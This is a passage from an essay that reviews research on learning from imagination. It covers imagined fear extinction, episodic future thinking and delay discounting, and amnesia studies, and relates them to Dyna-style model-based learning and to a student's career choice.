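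### Imagined cues with real outcomes

In the shock experiments, participants saw the face and imagined the outcome. In several other experiments that researchers often cite as evidence of learning from imagination, the outcome was real, and only the thing that people or animals learned about was absent.

The clearest case is an experiment in rats that Holland published in 1981, described in *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations*. The rats first learned that a tone came before a sweet food. Holland then paired the tone with a drug that made them ill, without giving them the food. When he later offered them the food, they ate less of it, although they had never fallen ill after eating it. Apparently the tone brought the food to mind, and the rats associated the absent food with the illness.

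Another possibility is that the rats turned against the food only at the end, when it reminded them of the tone and the tone reminded them of being ill. Holland tested this with rats that had received the food before the tone. These rats should have been especially likely to link the food to illness through the tone, but they did not avoid the food. This suggests that the change in the other rats happened while the food was absent, which is good evidence that a brain can update its estimate of something that is not there. But the rats really did become ill, so they did not need to imagine a bad outcome.

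The same distinction applies to imagined extinction, in which people lose a fear by imagining what they are afraid of. In *Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination*, Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018) studied people who had learned to associate a sound with a shock. In a stage without shocks, some people heard the sound and others only imagined it. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, imagining the sound worked as well as hearing it. People who imagined birds and rain instead stayed afraid of the sound, so neither the passage of time nor pleasant imagery seems to explain the result. Mount Sinai reports that imagined extinction was more effective in people whose primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound, was more active.

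Under the one-step rule, if the situation these people imagined had a value of −5 and the outcome was 0, the prediction error was +5. They imagined the sound, but the absence of a shock was real. The experiment therefore shows that an imagined situation can stand in for a real one in learning, which Dyna also requires, but not whether an imagined outcome can stand in for a reward. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, predicted who would lose their fear in the group that imagined the sound but not in the group that heard it, which suggests that this activity plays a role particular to imagination.

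*Fear in the Theater of the Mind* supports the same limited conclusion, using fear instead of reward. It reports three experiments in which people learned to fear an object while only picturing it, and this fear carried over when they saw the object.

Later work suggests that imagined extinction depends less on mental images than it first appeared, and may be weaker. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning* reports that people could unlearn a fear through imagery, but that this may take more repetitions than real exposure. In *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025) compared 30 people with aphantasia, who can't voluntarily form mental images, with two groups of 30 people with ordinary imagery. All the participants learned to associate a picture of an object with electric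 shocks, then thought about the object without any shocks. During this second stage, one group with ordinary imagery kept their eyes closed, and the other stared at a bright screen, which disrupts mental images. The fear response declined in all three groups.

People can therefore unlearn a fear by thinking about its object without seeing it in the mind's eye. This supports the rival explanation, that the student's ambition depends mostly on words. But mental images may still affect feelings. Monzel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people with aphantasia had a weaker bodily response than other people to reading frightening stories, but about the same response to frightening pictures. Mental images may therefore matter most when the imagined scene itself has to produce the feeling. In extinction it doesn't have to, because the new information comes from the absence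 of a shock.

### Foods that nobody had tasted

The student has to evaluate something new, whereas most of these experiments used familiar people, places and sensations. Barron, Dolan and Behrens (2013) came closer to her situation by asking people to evaluate combinations of familiar foods that they had never tasted together, such as tea and jelly. Brain scans suggested that people did this by activating their memories of both ingredients together, in the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

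A learned evaluator doesn't need a stored value for tea jelly if it can build one from the values of tea and jelly. Byrnes suggests a simple way to do this, where the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. An average would be far off for many foods, since plenty of people like both garlic and chocolate but wouldn't want them together. Benoit and colleagues cite earlier work in which activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how pleasant an imagined meeting would be, even after the researchers accounted for how much people liked the person and the place. So people seem to respond to the combination as well as to its parts.

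Someone who works out the value of a new food when asked about it might not retain that value after she answers, as in model-based choice. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether such values are accurate. Someone who has never had tea jelly can estimate its value, but she has to taste it to find out whether she was right.

### Expecting a reward and knowing about it

Byrnes also distinguishes between believing that something will be good and expecting it viscerally, which bears on the student. Before his first bite of a Swedish layer cake, he would have agreed that it was going to be delicious, but he did not viscerally expect it to be. He attributes the visceral expectation to learned evaluators that people can't adjust at will. These evaluators prepare the body and make a plan attractive or unattractive, and they learn from what the innate circuits signal afterwards.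 Once he had eaten the cake, the thought of eating it attracted him, and so did plans that seemed likely to lead to it, such as hinting to his family before his birthday.

The experiments on imagined shocks give this distinction some support, because the face became more frightening to the students even though they knew that no shock was coming. But knowing and expecting are probably not as separate as the cake example suggests. Verbal instructions alone can change a learned fear, and Monzel's participants unlearned one without forming an image. So some beliefs seem to affect the visceral system without a vivid scene or a new experience.

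Another objection is that plans like ordering a cake may not come from evaluating imagined outcomes at all. Someone who orders a cake a week ahead may picture only the eating. She has learned from other people that cakes can be ordered and then arrive, and she may order ahead because people around her do. Similarly, school-leavers may compare universities because people their age do, or because it suits the kind of person they want to be. On this view, long-term planning is mostly habits that people pick up from one another. The objection has some force, because direct reinforcement could not easily connect an order with a cake that arrives a week later.

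However, a world model could make that connection. Copying others also doesn't easily explain why the student chose marine biology when most of her classmates, who had the same school and advice, did not. But the objection does explain much of how she pursues it. She chooses courses this autumn because her school requires it, and she knows which ones lead to the career because a teacher or a website told her.

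The two accounts could also be partly compatible. Byrnes counts the wish for approval among the innate drives, so a plan copied from other people could still get its value from an innate signal. The student may picture her parents' faces when she tells them about her career more often than she pictures counting plankton. She can imagine their reaction easily and probably quite accurately. That could be enough to make her choose the courses, even if she has no idea whether she would like the work.

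## Does imagining the future make people more patient?

Imagining a survey ship may make the student value it, but the ship is about ten years away, and delay discounting reduces its value to her this autumn. Imagination might also help by reducing how much she discounts for the delay. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, most of them with small sums of money.

### Measuring impatience

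A typical question is whether someone would rather have $50 now or $100 in a month. *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss* (Epstein, Paluch and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version that adjusts the immediate offer after each answer. If a woman prefers to wait, the offer rises to $75, and if she then takes the $75, it falls to $62.50. Each change is half the size of the last, and after six choices the offer is close to her indifference point, the immediate sum she likes as much as the later $100. The experimenters repeat this for several delays, which in this study ranged from one month to ten years.

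A simple curve, called a hyperbola, usually fits the indifference points well:

V = A/(1 + kD)

V is what the reward is worth now, A is its amount, D is the delay, and k is the person's discount rate. At a k of 0.02 per day, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/1.6, or $62.50. At a k of 0.01, it is worth 100/1.3, or about $76.90. Someone offered $70 now should therefore take it at the higher rate and refuse it at the lower one.

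The fixed discount factor γ in the one-step rule removes the same fraction of a reward's worth at every step, so adding the same delay to two rewards never changes which one a person prefers. The hyperbola falls quickly at first and then flattens, so the preference can reverse. At a k of 0.02, $70 now beats $100 in 30 days. If both are 60 days further away, however, they are worth about $31.80 and $35.70, and the same person would rather wait for the $100.

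Some researchers prefer a measure that doesn't assume a particular curve. They plot the indifference points against the delay, scale both axes from 0 to 1, and calculate the area under the line. An area of 1 means that delay doesn't reduce the reward's value to the person. If we measure the two people in the example at 30 and 60 days, the impatient one has an area of 0.68 and the patient one 0.79.

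### The standard experiment

*Putting prospection into practice* (Brown and Stein, 2022) describes how most of these experiments work. The researcher asks participants to name pleasant events, such as a family reunion in a park, that could really happen at certain times (for example, in three months and in a year). Participants then describe each event in a few present-tense sentences, including where they are, who is with them and how they feel. They read or hear this description, called a cue, and imagine the event while choosing between the sums of money.

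The first such experiment, by Jan Peters and Christian Büchel in 2010, used much shorter cues. They found that people discounted less steeply when the screen showed a few words about one of their own future events. A year later, Roland Benoit and colleagues asked people either to imagine spending a sum of money at a future time or to think about what it could buy. Hollis-Hansen, O'Donnell and colleagues (2019), in *Improvements in episodic future thinking methodology*, calculated that imagining the spending increased choices of the later reward by 0.31 standard deviations. They could not calculate a comparable figure for Peters and Büchel's experiment because the paper did not give enough data.

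*Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) reports data from 44 people aged 13 to 16, only slightly younger than the student. In an interview, they listed events they expected within about seven months, such as visiting an uncle in 42 days. On another day, they chose between €10 now and larger sums later. On half of the trials, the later sum appeared with a label for an event expected on the day it would be paid. On the other half, it appeared with a row of number signs. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen decision as a gift card, so the choices had real consequences.

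The participants discounted less when they saw the labels. The effect size, dz, was 0.44, so the average change was a little under half the standard deviation of the individual changes. The change was modest in money, since at the typical discount rates €20 in 42 days was worth about €11.20 without a label and €12.10 with one.

If we extend the curve to ten years at the same rates, a reward keeps about 1.4% of its worth without the labels and 1.7% with them. We can't take these figures literally, because the experiment covered only a few months and people may not discount careers as they discount gift cards. But if the student did discount her career this way, such a small change in patience would hardly affect her choice of courses.

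### The average effect

*Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2022) combined 174 results from 58 studies, with 3,882 participants in total. On average, imagining the future made choices more farsighted by 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). The average person who imagined the future was therefore more patient than about 67% of people in the comparison conditions.

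The results varied widely. Sampling error explained only about a fifth of the variation, and the rest came from real differences between studies and between results within the same study. The estimates of Rösch and colleagues imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.4. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one in seven is zero or negative.

Some of these differences are related to what people imagined and who they were. The effect was 0.71 when people imagined something connected with the choice, such as spending the delayed money, and 0.39 when they imagined any future event. The effect was also larger for pleasant and vivid events, and in groups that tend to choose impulsively, including smokers and people with obesity (0.60, against 0.37 in other people). The result for imagined spending is encouraging for the student because she is picturing the career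 itself, not an unrelated holiday.

Studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, which could inflate the average. Rösch and colleagues looked hard for unpublished work, which supplied 16% of their results. These unpublished results averaged 0.31, which was not significantly different from zero but also not significantly smaller than the average of the published ones. Statistical tests for missing studies gave conflicting results. One showed that less precise studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias, while another showed no relationship between effect size and sample size. A correction that fills in the apparently missing studies added 13 and reduced the overall average to 0.30.

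Two later meta-analyses found similar averages. *The Effect of Episodic Future Thinking on Intertemporal Monetary Choice* (Cheng, Bi and Wu, 2023) included only choices about money and added studies published in Chinese. Across 89 results from 8,397 people, the average effect was 0.50, and a test found no sign of publication bias. *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies of adults with overweight or obesity and found an effect of 0.55 on discounting and 0.31 on food choices. The meta-analyses draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sets of studies would be. When Rösch and colleagues wrote, no one had published a large replication with a plan registered in advance.

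### What the comparison group does

The meaning of a difference in patience depends on what the comparison group did. If that group saw only a blank screen, the people given cues might have been more patient for reasons that have little to do with the future, such as being in a better mood or having just written about their lives.

Many researchers therefore ask the comparison group to describe pleasant recent events in the same detail. This matches the writing, vividness and personal content, so the groups differ only in whether they think about the past or the future. But recalling last weekend might also make people more patient, either by leading them to think about next weekend or for other reasons. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) found that memories did so inconsistently. In one of its experiments, recalling specific events reduced discounting by the area measure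 but not by the hyperbola. If memories do make people more patient, experiments with this comparison underestimate how much imagining the future increases patience.

Hollis-Hansen and colleagues tried to solve the problem with phone games. They recruited 53 people who said they would rather have $50 now than $75 in three months, and everyone played three games for five minutes each. One group then wrote about future events, another about events from the past six days, and a third about the games they had just played. The first group discounted less than both other groups. The two comparison groups did not differ significantly, but with only 17 or 18 people in each, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

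The larger body of evidence suggests that the choice of comparison makes little difference. Rösch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 when the comparison differed only in its direction in time, and 0.45 with other comparisons. Cheng and colleagues also found no significant difference between types of comparison. So it is unlikely that imagining the future works only because it involves a pleasant, vivid scene.

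### Could participants be trying to help?

A participant who describes her future in detail and then chooses between money now and money later may guess what the researcher hopes to find. If she chooses to wait in order to be helpful, her choice reflects politeness rather than patience. Psychologists call hints about a study's purpose demand characteristics.

In 2018, Rung and Madden showed that participants can sometimes work out a study's purpose from its instructions. A year later, they designed a comparison condition that should have put more pressure on participants to choose patiently than imagining the future does. Imagining the future still had the larger effect, which is hard to explain if participants were only trying to help the researchers.

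Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants in each study could have guessed its purpose. The average effect was 0.53 where guessing was hardest, 0.20 in the middle group and 0.38 where it was easiest. If guessing produced the effect, the effect should have been smallest where guessing was hardest, but it was largest there. The studies also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

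A clinical trial has a similar problem, because patients may improve if they expect a treatment to help. In *Translating episodic future thinking manipulations for clinical use*, Rung and Epstein (2020) therefore designed a comparison task in which people thought about health information and could reasonably expect to benefit from it. Among 254 people recruited online, those who imagined the future still discounted less than those who did this task. In *Episodic future thinking in type 2 diabetes*, Brown, Bickel and colleagues (2023) found the same in adults with type 2 diabetes and obesity.

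These tests make it unlikely that demand accounts for most of the effect, but it could still account for some of it. Brown and Stein also point out that the earlier tests were online, and that people may behave differently when they meet the researcher in person. Given the possible demand effects and the missing studies, 0.3 is a safer estimate of the effect than 0.44 or 0.50.

### Months later, and away from money

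Most of these experiments measure patience within minutes of people imagining the future, usually with the cue still in view. To help a student choose a career, the change in patience would have to last, or she would at least have to be able to renew it herself.

In Li's *Imagining the Future: Future Imagination Training Decreases Delay Discounting* (2021), 79 young people attended five sessions over a month. Half described future events, starting one week ahead in the first session and reaching 50 years ahead in the last. The other half described present-day events. By the end, the first group discounted delayed rewards less than the second. Li measured discounting just after the final session, so the result shows that the effect survives repetition but doesn't show whether it lasts after the training ends.

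Epstein and colleagues ran a longer trial with 64 adults who had prediabetes, meaning their blood sugar was above normal but below the level for diabetes. Everyone joined the same weight-loss programme. From the seventh week, half of them also wrote cues for events up to ten years ahead, and an app reminded them to imagine these events, at first three times a day. The others received reminders to check in but no cues. Over six months, discounting fell more in the group with cues. This difference also appeared when researchers tested people without showing them the cues, although it was only just significant (p = 0.048).

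The test without cues is relevant to the claim that imagination changes stored values, because a person who can see a cue may be using the imagined scene to work out her choice. In this trial, some effect of the imagining must have lasted until the test. That effect could have been a changed value, but after months of practice, people might also have recalled the scenes without a reminder.

The extra patience did not measurably improve health. Participants lost almost 10 kilograms on average, and 68% no longer had blood sugar in the prediabetic range, but the two groups did not differ in weight, blood sugar or physical activity. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the programme worked so well that it left little room for further improvement. That is plausible, but the trial was also small. With about 32 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard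 deviations or more, which is more than twice the effect Colton and colleagues found for food choices.

Shorter studies of eating give mixed results. Brown and Stein describe one in which women with overweight or obesity listened to recordings of their cues while eating dinner in a food court, and ate fewer calories. In *Does Episodic Future Thinking Repair Immediacy Bias*, 67 adults with prediabetes either imagined future events or did a comparison task. Imagining the future reduced discounting, but according to Brown and Stein it did not change how much participants ate in the laboratory or how much food they said they would buy. *Bleak present, bright future* (2021) also reports lower discounting and no significant change in demand for food.

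The evidence on drugs and alcohol is more favourable. Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, list 21 comparisons, mostly involving smokers and drinkers. Discounting fell significantly in 17 of them. In 18 of the 21, researchers also measured demand for the substance or its use, with these results:

| | Demand or use fell | Demand or use did not fall |
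|---|---|---|
| Discounting fell | 12 | 2 |
| Discounting did not fall | 3 | 1 |

Discounting and substance demand or use usually fell together, but the table gives little evidence that one change caused the other. Demand or use fell in 12 of the 14 comparisons where discounting fell, and in three of the four where it did not. Chen and colleagues warn against assuming that lower discounting reduces substance use, since few studies have tested which change comes first. People who imagine a future without cigarettes might want cigarettes less without becoming more patient about money.

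Many of these studies also measured demand by asking people how much they would buy at various prices, and those answers are easier to change than a habit. Athamneh and colleagues recorded the actual drinking of people with alcohol use disorder and collected breath samples for 14 days, with text messages twice a day reminding participants to imagine their future events. Participants drank less per day, although two weeks is a short time in the course of an addiction.

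People's choices about money may not predict their choices about how to live. Health economists ask people how many years of life they would give up to live the rest in better health, and the answers depend partly on how much people discount later years. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) reports that imagining the future did not significantly change this kind of discounting. One null result is weak evidence against an effect. But giving up years of life for better health is closer to the student's choice than choosing between gift cards is, because it concerns whole years of life.

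## What produces that change in patience?

In many experiments on patience, participants never imagined the reward they were waiting for. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* gives the example of a reminder about a haircut, which has nothing to do with the money on offer. Someone who pictures the haircut and then chooses the later money hasn't imagined receiving or spending it, so she can't have learned what the money is worth that way. These experiments therefore don't support the simplest explanation, that imagining a later outcome gives it value and so makes people more willing to wait for it. That explanation would make the experiments on patience evidence that imagination could teach the student to want a distant career.

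### Four explanations and what they predict

Psychologists have proposed at least four explanations. People may evaluate the reward directly, by picturing what they will do with it. They may look further ahead in general, so that everything in the future counts for more. They may think about the future more concretely, which makes later money seem as real as money today. Or imagining may work by putting people in a good mood or drawing their attention away from the present, with the future itself mattering little. The mood and attention explanations lead to different predictions, so the table lists them separately.

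| If patience comes from | Pleasant but unrelated future event | Unpleasant future event | Pleasant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the imagined reward | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Looking further ahead | More patient | More patient | No effect |
| Thinking concretely about the future | More patient | More patient | No effect |
| A good mood | More patient | Less patient | More patient |
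| Attention drawn from the present | More patient | More patient | More patient |

Choices about money can't always separate these explanations. In the earlier example, $100 in 30 days is worth $62.50 now, at a discount rate of 0.02 per day. If imagining makes the later money 10% more attractive, it is worth $68.75 now. But if imagining instead makes the immediate money about 9% less attractive, the person will make the same choices.

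A lower discount rate has a different effect, which grows with the delay. Halving the rate raises the worth of the $100 by 23% at 30 days and by 75% at 300 days. Researchers could therefore, in principle, use the shape of the curve to tell what changed. But the hyperbola fitted people's choices so poorly when they imagined the future that Duff and colleagues abandoned it in their third experiment.

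### Does the imagined event have to involve the reward?

Imagining events unrelated to the choice does make people more patient, so direct evaluation can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, since the average effect in the meta-analysis by Rösch and colleagues was larger when people imagined something connected with the choice. Similarly, *Mix and Match* (O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein, 2018) describes earlier work in which imagining events with a financial element increased patience about money more than imagining events without one.

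O'Donnell and colleagues then tested whether the imagined event had to fall at the same time as the money. They randomly assigned 160 people online to describe either five future events, from one day to two years away, or five events from the previous 60 hours. Some participants saw each future event while deciding about money due at that time, while others saw the events in mixed order, so someone might read about a party next week while deciding about money in two years. Those who imagined the future had an average area under the curve of 0.65, against 0.53 for those who recalled recent events. Matching the times made no detectable difference (p = 0.76).

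Imagining a party next week doesn't help someone judge what $100 will be worth in two years, so direct evaluation doesn't easily explain this result. A general change in outlook explains it better. However, all the events fell within the two years that the choices covered, and the experiment could have missed a small advantage for matching.

Brain scans are often cited as evidence that imagination influences valuation. In *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, a 2010 experiment by Peters and Büchel, the shift towards the later money was greater in people who had more spontaneous imagery when they saw their own events. The shift was also related to how closely the hippocampus was coupled with the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes where activity reflected the value of the offers. Benoit and colleagues found a similar link between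 the hippocampus and the frontal lobes when people imagined spending the money.

These scans make it plausible that an imagined scene influences how the brain values an offer, but they don't show what the scene contributes. In Benoit's experiment, it could have contributed the pleasure of spending the money. In Peters and Büchel's, the event was usually separate from the money, so either any pleasure from the event carried over to the money or the scene worked in some other way. Both findings are also correlations, so an engaging scene might increase both coupling and patience without the coupling causing the patience.

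### Looking further ahead

People differ greatly in how far ahead they look. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which participants listed ten events they expected in their lives and said when each was likely to happen. Healthy people looked about five years ahead on average, while people addicted to heroin looked about nine days ahead. People with addictions also tend to discount delayed rewards steeply, but addiction could separately cause both the shorter horizon and the steeper discounting.

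*Prediction of delay discounting in intertemporal decisions by future thinking* (Eivazi, Hatami and colleagues, 2022) studied 114 healthy adults. Participants had one minute per period to name events they expected in the next week, in the next year, and five to ten years ahead. Those who named more events five to ten years ahead tended to discount delayed rewards less, with a correlation of −0.39. The reported statistics imply that only about 44 people contributed to this result. Patient people may make more long-term plans, so the correlation doesn't show that thinking about the distant future made anyone more patient.

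In an experiment that O'Donnell and colleagues describe, imagining three events at different delays reduced discounting, but imagining one event at the longest delay did not. This is harder to reconcile with a wider horizon, because if people only needed to look further ahead, the single distant event should have been enough. Perhaps people need several events to fill in the time between the present and the distant outcome, but that would be a different explanation from a wider horizon alone.

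### Concrete scenes, past and future

Details might matter because next June is usually an abstract date. In their third experiment, Duff and colleagues asked 87 students to make choices under several conditions. The students imagined specific future events in one condition, recalled specific past events in another, and in a third described items that someone could buy with NZ$1,000 in the future, including what each looked like. They also made choices without any of these tasks at the beginning of the first session and the end of the second.

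Imagining future events was the only task that made the students more patient than they had been at the beginning. They reported picturing whole scenes both when remembering and when imagining, but mostly separate objects when thinking about items to buy. Picturing a detailed scene was therefore not enough to make them more patient, and neither was thinking about future purchases. How vivid, exciting or pleasant the students found their thoughts didn't explain the difference either.

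This is good evidence that the future matters, but people tend to become more patient as they make more of these choices, and the students were somewhat more patient at the end than at the beginning. The advantage of imagining the future over the final choices was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

It is less clear how much concreteness adds. Duff and colleagues note that an earlier study did reduce discounting by asking people what they could buy with a specific sum in four months, so a definite date and amount may sometimes be enough without an imagined scene. Peters and Büchel found that imagery predicted the shift in choices, but O'Donnell and colleagues found that ratings of vividness did not. The O'Donnell result is weak evidence against an effect of vividness, because participants were asked to replace any event that seemed too vague,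 which probably left little variation in the ratings.

### Mood, bad news and the pull of the present

If a good mood produces patience, imagining something unpleasant should reduce it. *The Value of Emotion* reports this pattern across three studies. People chose the later money more often when they imagined pleasant events, less often when they imagined unpleasant ones, and about as often as usual when the events were neutral. In *Concreteness and emotional valence of episodic future thinking*, Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues (2019) also varied how pleasant the events were, and concluded that pleasantness and concreteness affect choices independently.

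Other studies contradict this pattern. In 2019, Adam Bulley and colleagues found that imagining unpleasant future events also reduced discounting. Results in people who use drugs or alcohol are mixed. According to Chen and colleagues, imagining the harm done by the substance increased discounting in one study, but imagining unpleasant events reduced it in a study of 138 drinkers. They suggest that the effect depends on control, because imagining a problem makes people plan ahead only if they can prevent it.

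That would explain some of the disagreement, but it could also matter whether the imagined event creates a need for the money. Someone who pictures her car breaking down in June may feel worse and still want $100 in June more than before, because she will need it for the repair. Someone who pictures a friend's funeral has no such reason. Studies that group all unpleasant events together could easily get opposite results.

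Memories are a better test of whether mood explains the effect. If it does, recalling a pleasant event should reduce discounting as much as imagining a pleasant future one. In the experiment by Duff and colleagues, discounting after recalling pleasant events was statistically equivalent to discounting at the start, within 0.2 standard deviations. Memories sometimes reduced discounting in their earlier experiments, so a good mood may help a little, but it is unlikely to explain most of the effect of imagining the future.

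The remaining possibility is that any absorbing scene makes immediate rewards less tempting. Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019) tested this with 250 people in *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*. One group imagined two future events, another recalled two past events, a third imagined something different happening where they were just then, and a fourth described their actual surroundings, such as the things on the desk. All four groups then made choices about money and chocolate, without any reminder of the earlier task.

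Overall, the four groups were equally patient. The researchers then looked only at the 88 people who had given the highest possible rating for vividness, or for attention to the present, at least once. Among them, the group that had described its surroundings was less patient than each of the three groups that had pictured something else, and those three did not differ significantly from one another.

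The second result supports the attention explanation only weakly. Choosing people by their ratings undoes the random assignment, because someone who finds it easy to picture the future may differ from someone who finds it easy to concentrate on a desk. It also left only 16 people in the group that imagined an alternative present. The result for all 250 people keeps the random assignment, and it suggests that a few minutes of imagining may have little effect once the cues are gone.

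### Patience without imagined scenes

If people had to simulate a later reward to value it, those who can barely imagine events should care little about the future. Kwan and colleagues tested this in papers from 2012 and 2013 and found that people with amnesia discounted money normally. *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) reports detailed results for six people. One of them, K.C., had once described his mind as blank when he tried to think about the next day. All six valued later sums of $100 and $2,000 within the normal range, roughly between the 25th and 81st percentiles.

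Kwan also asked how they had chosen. One man, D.A., estimated inflation and interest rates, and most of the others mentioned a gut feeling. K.C. could not imagine ways to spend the money and supposed he would "put it in the bank". None of the six reported spontaneously picturing an occasion for spending the money. They could apparently answer the questions from general knowledge about money and time.

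They might still have needed imagined scenes to become more patient than usual. Kwan tested this at least a month later, in an experiment also published as *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting*. Participants used calendars to help them list plans and likely events from their own lives, such as a granddaughter's birthday party. One man's mother supplied some of the items on his list. Participants then tried to imagine each event before choosing between sums of money.

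| Person | Change in patience, as a percentile of healthy people's changes |
|---|---|
| K.C. | 5th |
| D.A. | 18th |
| S.N. | 27th–30th |
| L.D. | 30th–32nd |
| D.G. | 73rd–75th |
| B.L. | 88th–90th |

Kwan counts five of the six as normal and K.C. as borderline. But some healthy people became less patient when they imagined the future, so a normal result doesn't mean the person benefited. The strongest evidence comes from D.G. and B.L., who clearly became more patient. D.G. is especially informative because he still described future events very poorly (below the 1st percentile) when Kwan later gave him personal cues instead of single words.

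Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie (2015), in *How Do Lesion Studies Elucidate the Role of the Hippocampus*, discuss why their own patients had not benefited. Like Kwan's patients, they had amnesia and damage to the medial temporal lobe, and they discounted normally without cues. But they had to imagine spending a specified sum in a standard setting, such as $54 at a bar in a month's time. The patients mostly described specific events, but in very little detail. Healthy participants did become more patient, and those who described more sensory detail changed more.

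The difference in cues could reconcile the two studies. A man who can't picture his granddaughter's party still knows that he loves her and that she will be a year older. Spending $54 at a bar carries little meaning of this kind, so a patient who can't picture the scene may have nothing to make the future more attractive. Palombo and colleagues point out that Kwan did not record what the patients thought about while choosing. If this explanation is right, they would have thought more about general facts and less about the details of a scene.

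Surviving brain tissue could also explain some of the difference. K.C. and D.A. had the most widespread damage of Kwan's patients and responded least to the cues, while B.L.'s damage was confined to one part of the hippocampus. With so few patients, chance may also have played a part.

### Waiting for real, and damage to the prefrontal cortex

Unlike the patients, rats with hippocampal damage usually become impatient. One reason may be that rats have to live through each wait. In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting When Delays and Rewards Are Experienced*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to seven patients with amnesia and 16 healthy people. They could see a photograph immediately, partly hidden by black lines, or wait up to 25 seconds to see all of it. The participants did not know what the photograph would show.

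The patients made normal choices about hypothetical money but not about the photographs. As the wait grew longer, healthy people more often settled for the partly hidden photograph, while the patients tended to keep waiting. The patients may have had trouble combining the length of a wait with the pleasure of a photograph, or recalling earlier waits well enough to learn from them. They may also have had slight trouble with the choices about money, because the study was too small to detect any but very large differences.

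This makes the normal results for money less reassuring. People can answer a question about $100 next year without experiencing the wait, and most adults know roughly what $100 will buy. The student has no similar knowledge of what ten years of training will feel like. If valuing an experience depends more on the hippocampus than answering a question about money does, the patients' normal discounting of money may not extend to choices like hers.

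Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has a different effect. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 patients who had such damage with 41 healthy people. Healthy people discounted a large sum (€1,500 or $2,000) less steeply than a small one (€80 or $100), as people usually do. The patients discounted both sums at about the same rate and were more impatient than healthy people about the large one.

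Imagining personal future events still made the patients more willing to wait, even though this kind of damage impairs imagining the future. The area under the curve rose by 0.17 in the patients and by 0.26 in the healthy group. The difference between the groups was not significant, but a further analysis gave only very slight support for an equal benefit. The patients' choices also became less consistent when they imagined events.

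The researchers suggest that these patients have trouble starting to construct a scene. A familiar event starts the process, and their intact hippocampus can then build the rest. The damage included the anterior cingulate cortex, where Peters and Büchel had found value signals coupled with the hippocampus. That coupling may be part of how imagining works in a healthy brain, but people apparently don't need it to become more patient.

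### Patience and stored value

Episodic simulation therefore helps people value delayed money, but it isn't necessary, since K.C. valued delayed money normally although he couldn't picture how he would spend it. It isn't sufficient either, because healthy people can picture an event in detail without becoming more patient. It may matter more for unfamiliar outcomes. *Effects of prospective thinking on intertemporal choice* reports that familiar and unfamiliar future settings reduced discounting equally, but that coupling between the hippocampus and the anterior cingulate cortex predicted a reward's value only in unfamiliar settings. A survey ship is unfamiliar to the student, so she may rely on her hippocampus more than someone choosing between sums of money.

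None of these experiments shows a lasting change in the stored value of a particular outcome. *The role of simulation in intertemporal choices* describes a study that measured discounting a week after people had imagined rewards in a scanner. Those whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded almost as strongly to future rewards as to present ones were more patient, but this could be a stable difference between people rather than an effect of the imagining. In the trial by Epstein and colleagues, months of practice did reduce discounting even in a test without cues, but the test measured patience about money in general.

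*Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* gives a hypothetical example of what a stored change might look like. A man who pictures himself in hospital after a heart attack stops buying beef, and after enough repetition he no longer needs the picture each time he goes shopping. A Dyna agent would do the same, but the man might instead have made a rule for himself or formed a new habit.

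Researchers could test for such a change by offering people places on two weekend courses on the same date. Participants would repeatedly imagine attending one course, chosen at random, and only read about the other. A month later, the researchers would measure how much immediate money each person would accept instead of each course. They would give no cues and would add a distracting task to make planning difficult. Looking further ahead or being in a better mood should make both courses more attractive. If imagining had changed a stored value, the imagined course should gain more value than the other.

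## What happens to learned value when the world model is wrong?

People who came to value the imagined course more might still be wrong about it, because they would have learned from a weekend they only imagined. A Dyna agent has the same problem, since it learns from an imagined event exactly as it does from a real one. Researchers can study this more precisely in machines than in people, because they can read an agent's stored values and compare them with the correct ones.

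### Four sources of error

The student's world model may be wrong about which events lead to which. She may think, for instance, that most people with a doctorate in marine biology go on to do research at sea. She may also be right about the events but wrong about the reward, if she pictures three weeks on a ship but not how seasick she would be.

The one-step rule adds another source of error because it relies on the stored value of the next situation. If she imagines that her degree leads to a job as an expedition leader, the degree takes on some of the value she gives that job, a value she has never been able to test. If she compared several careers and chose the one that looked best, she has probably overrated it, even if she judged each one without bias.

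Better information about jobs would correct her predictions of what follows what, but it would not tell her whether she gets seasick.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A 20-step imagined path then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no errors, and a 100-step path has a 0.6% chance. After a mistake, the model continues from a state the agent would not be in, so the later steps may be plausible but irrelevant.

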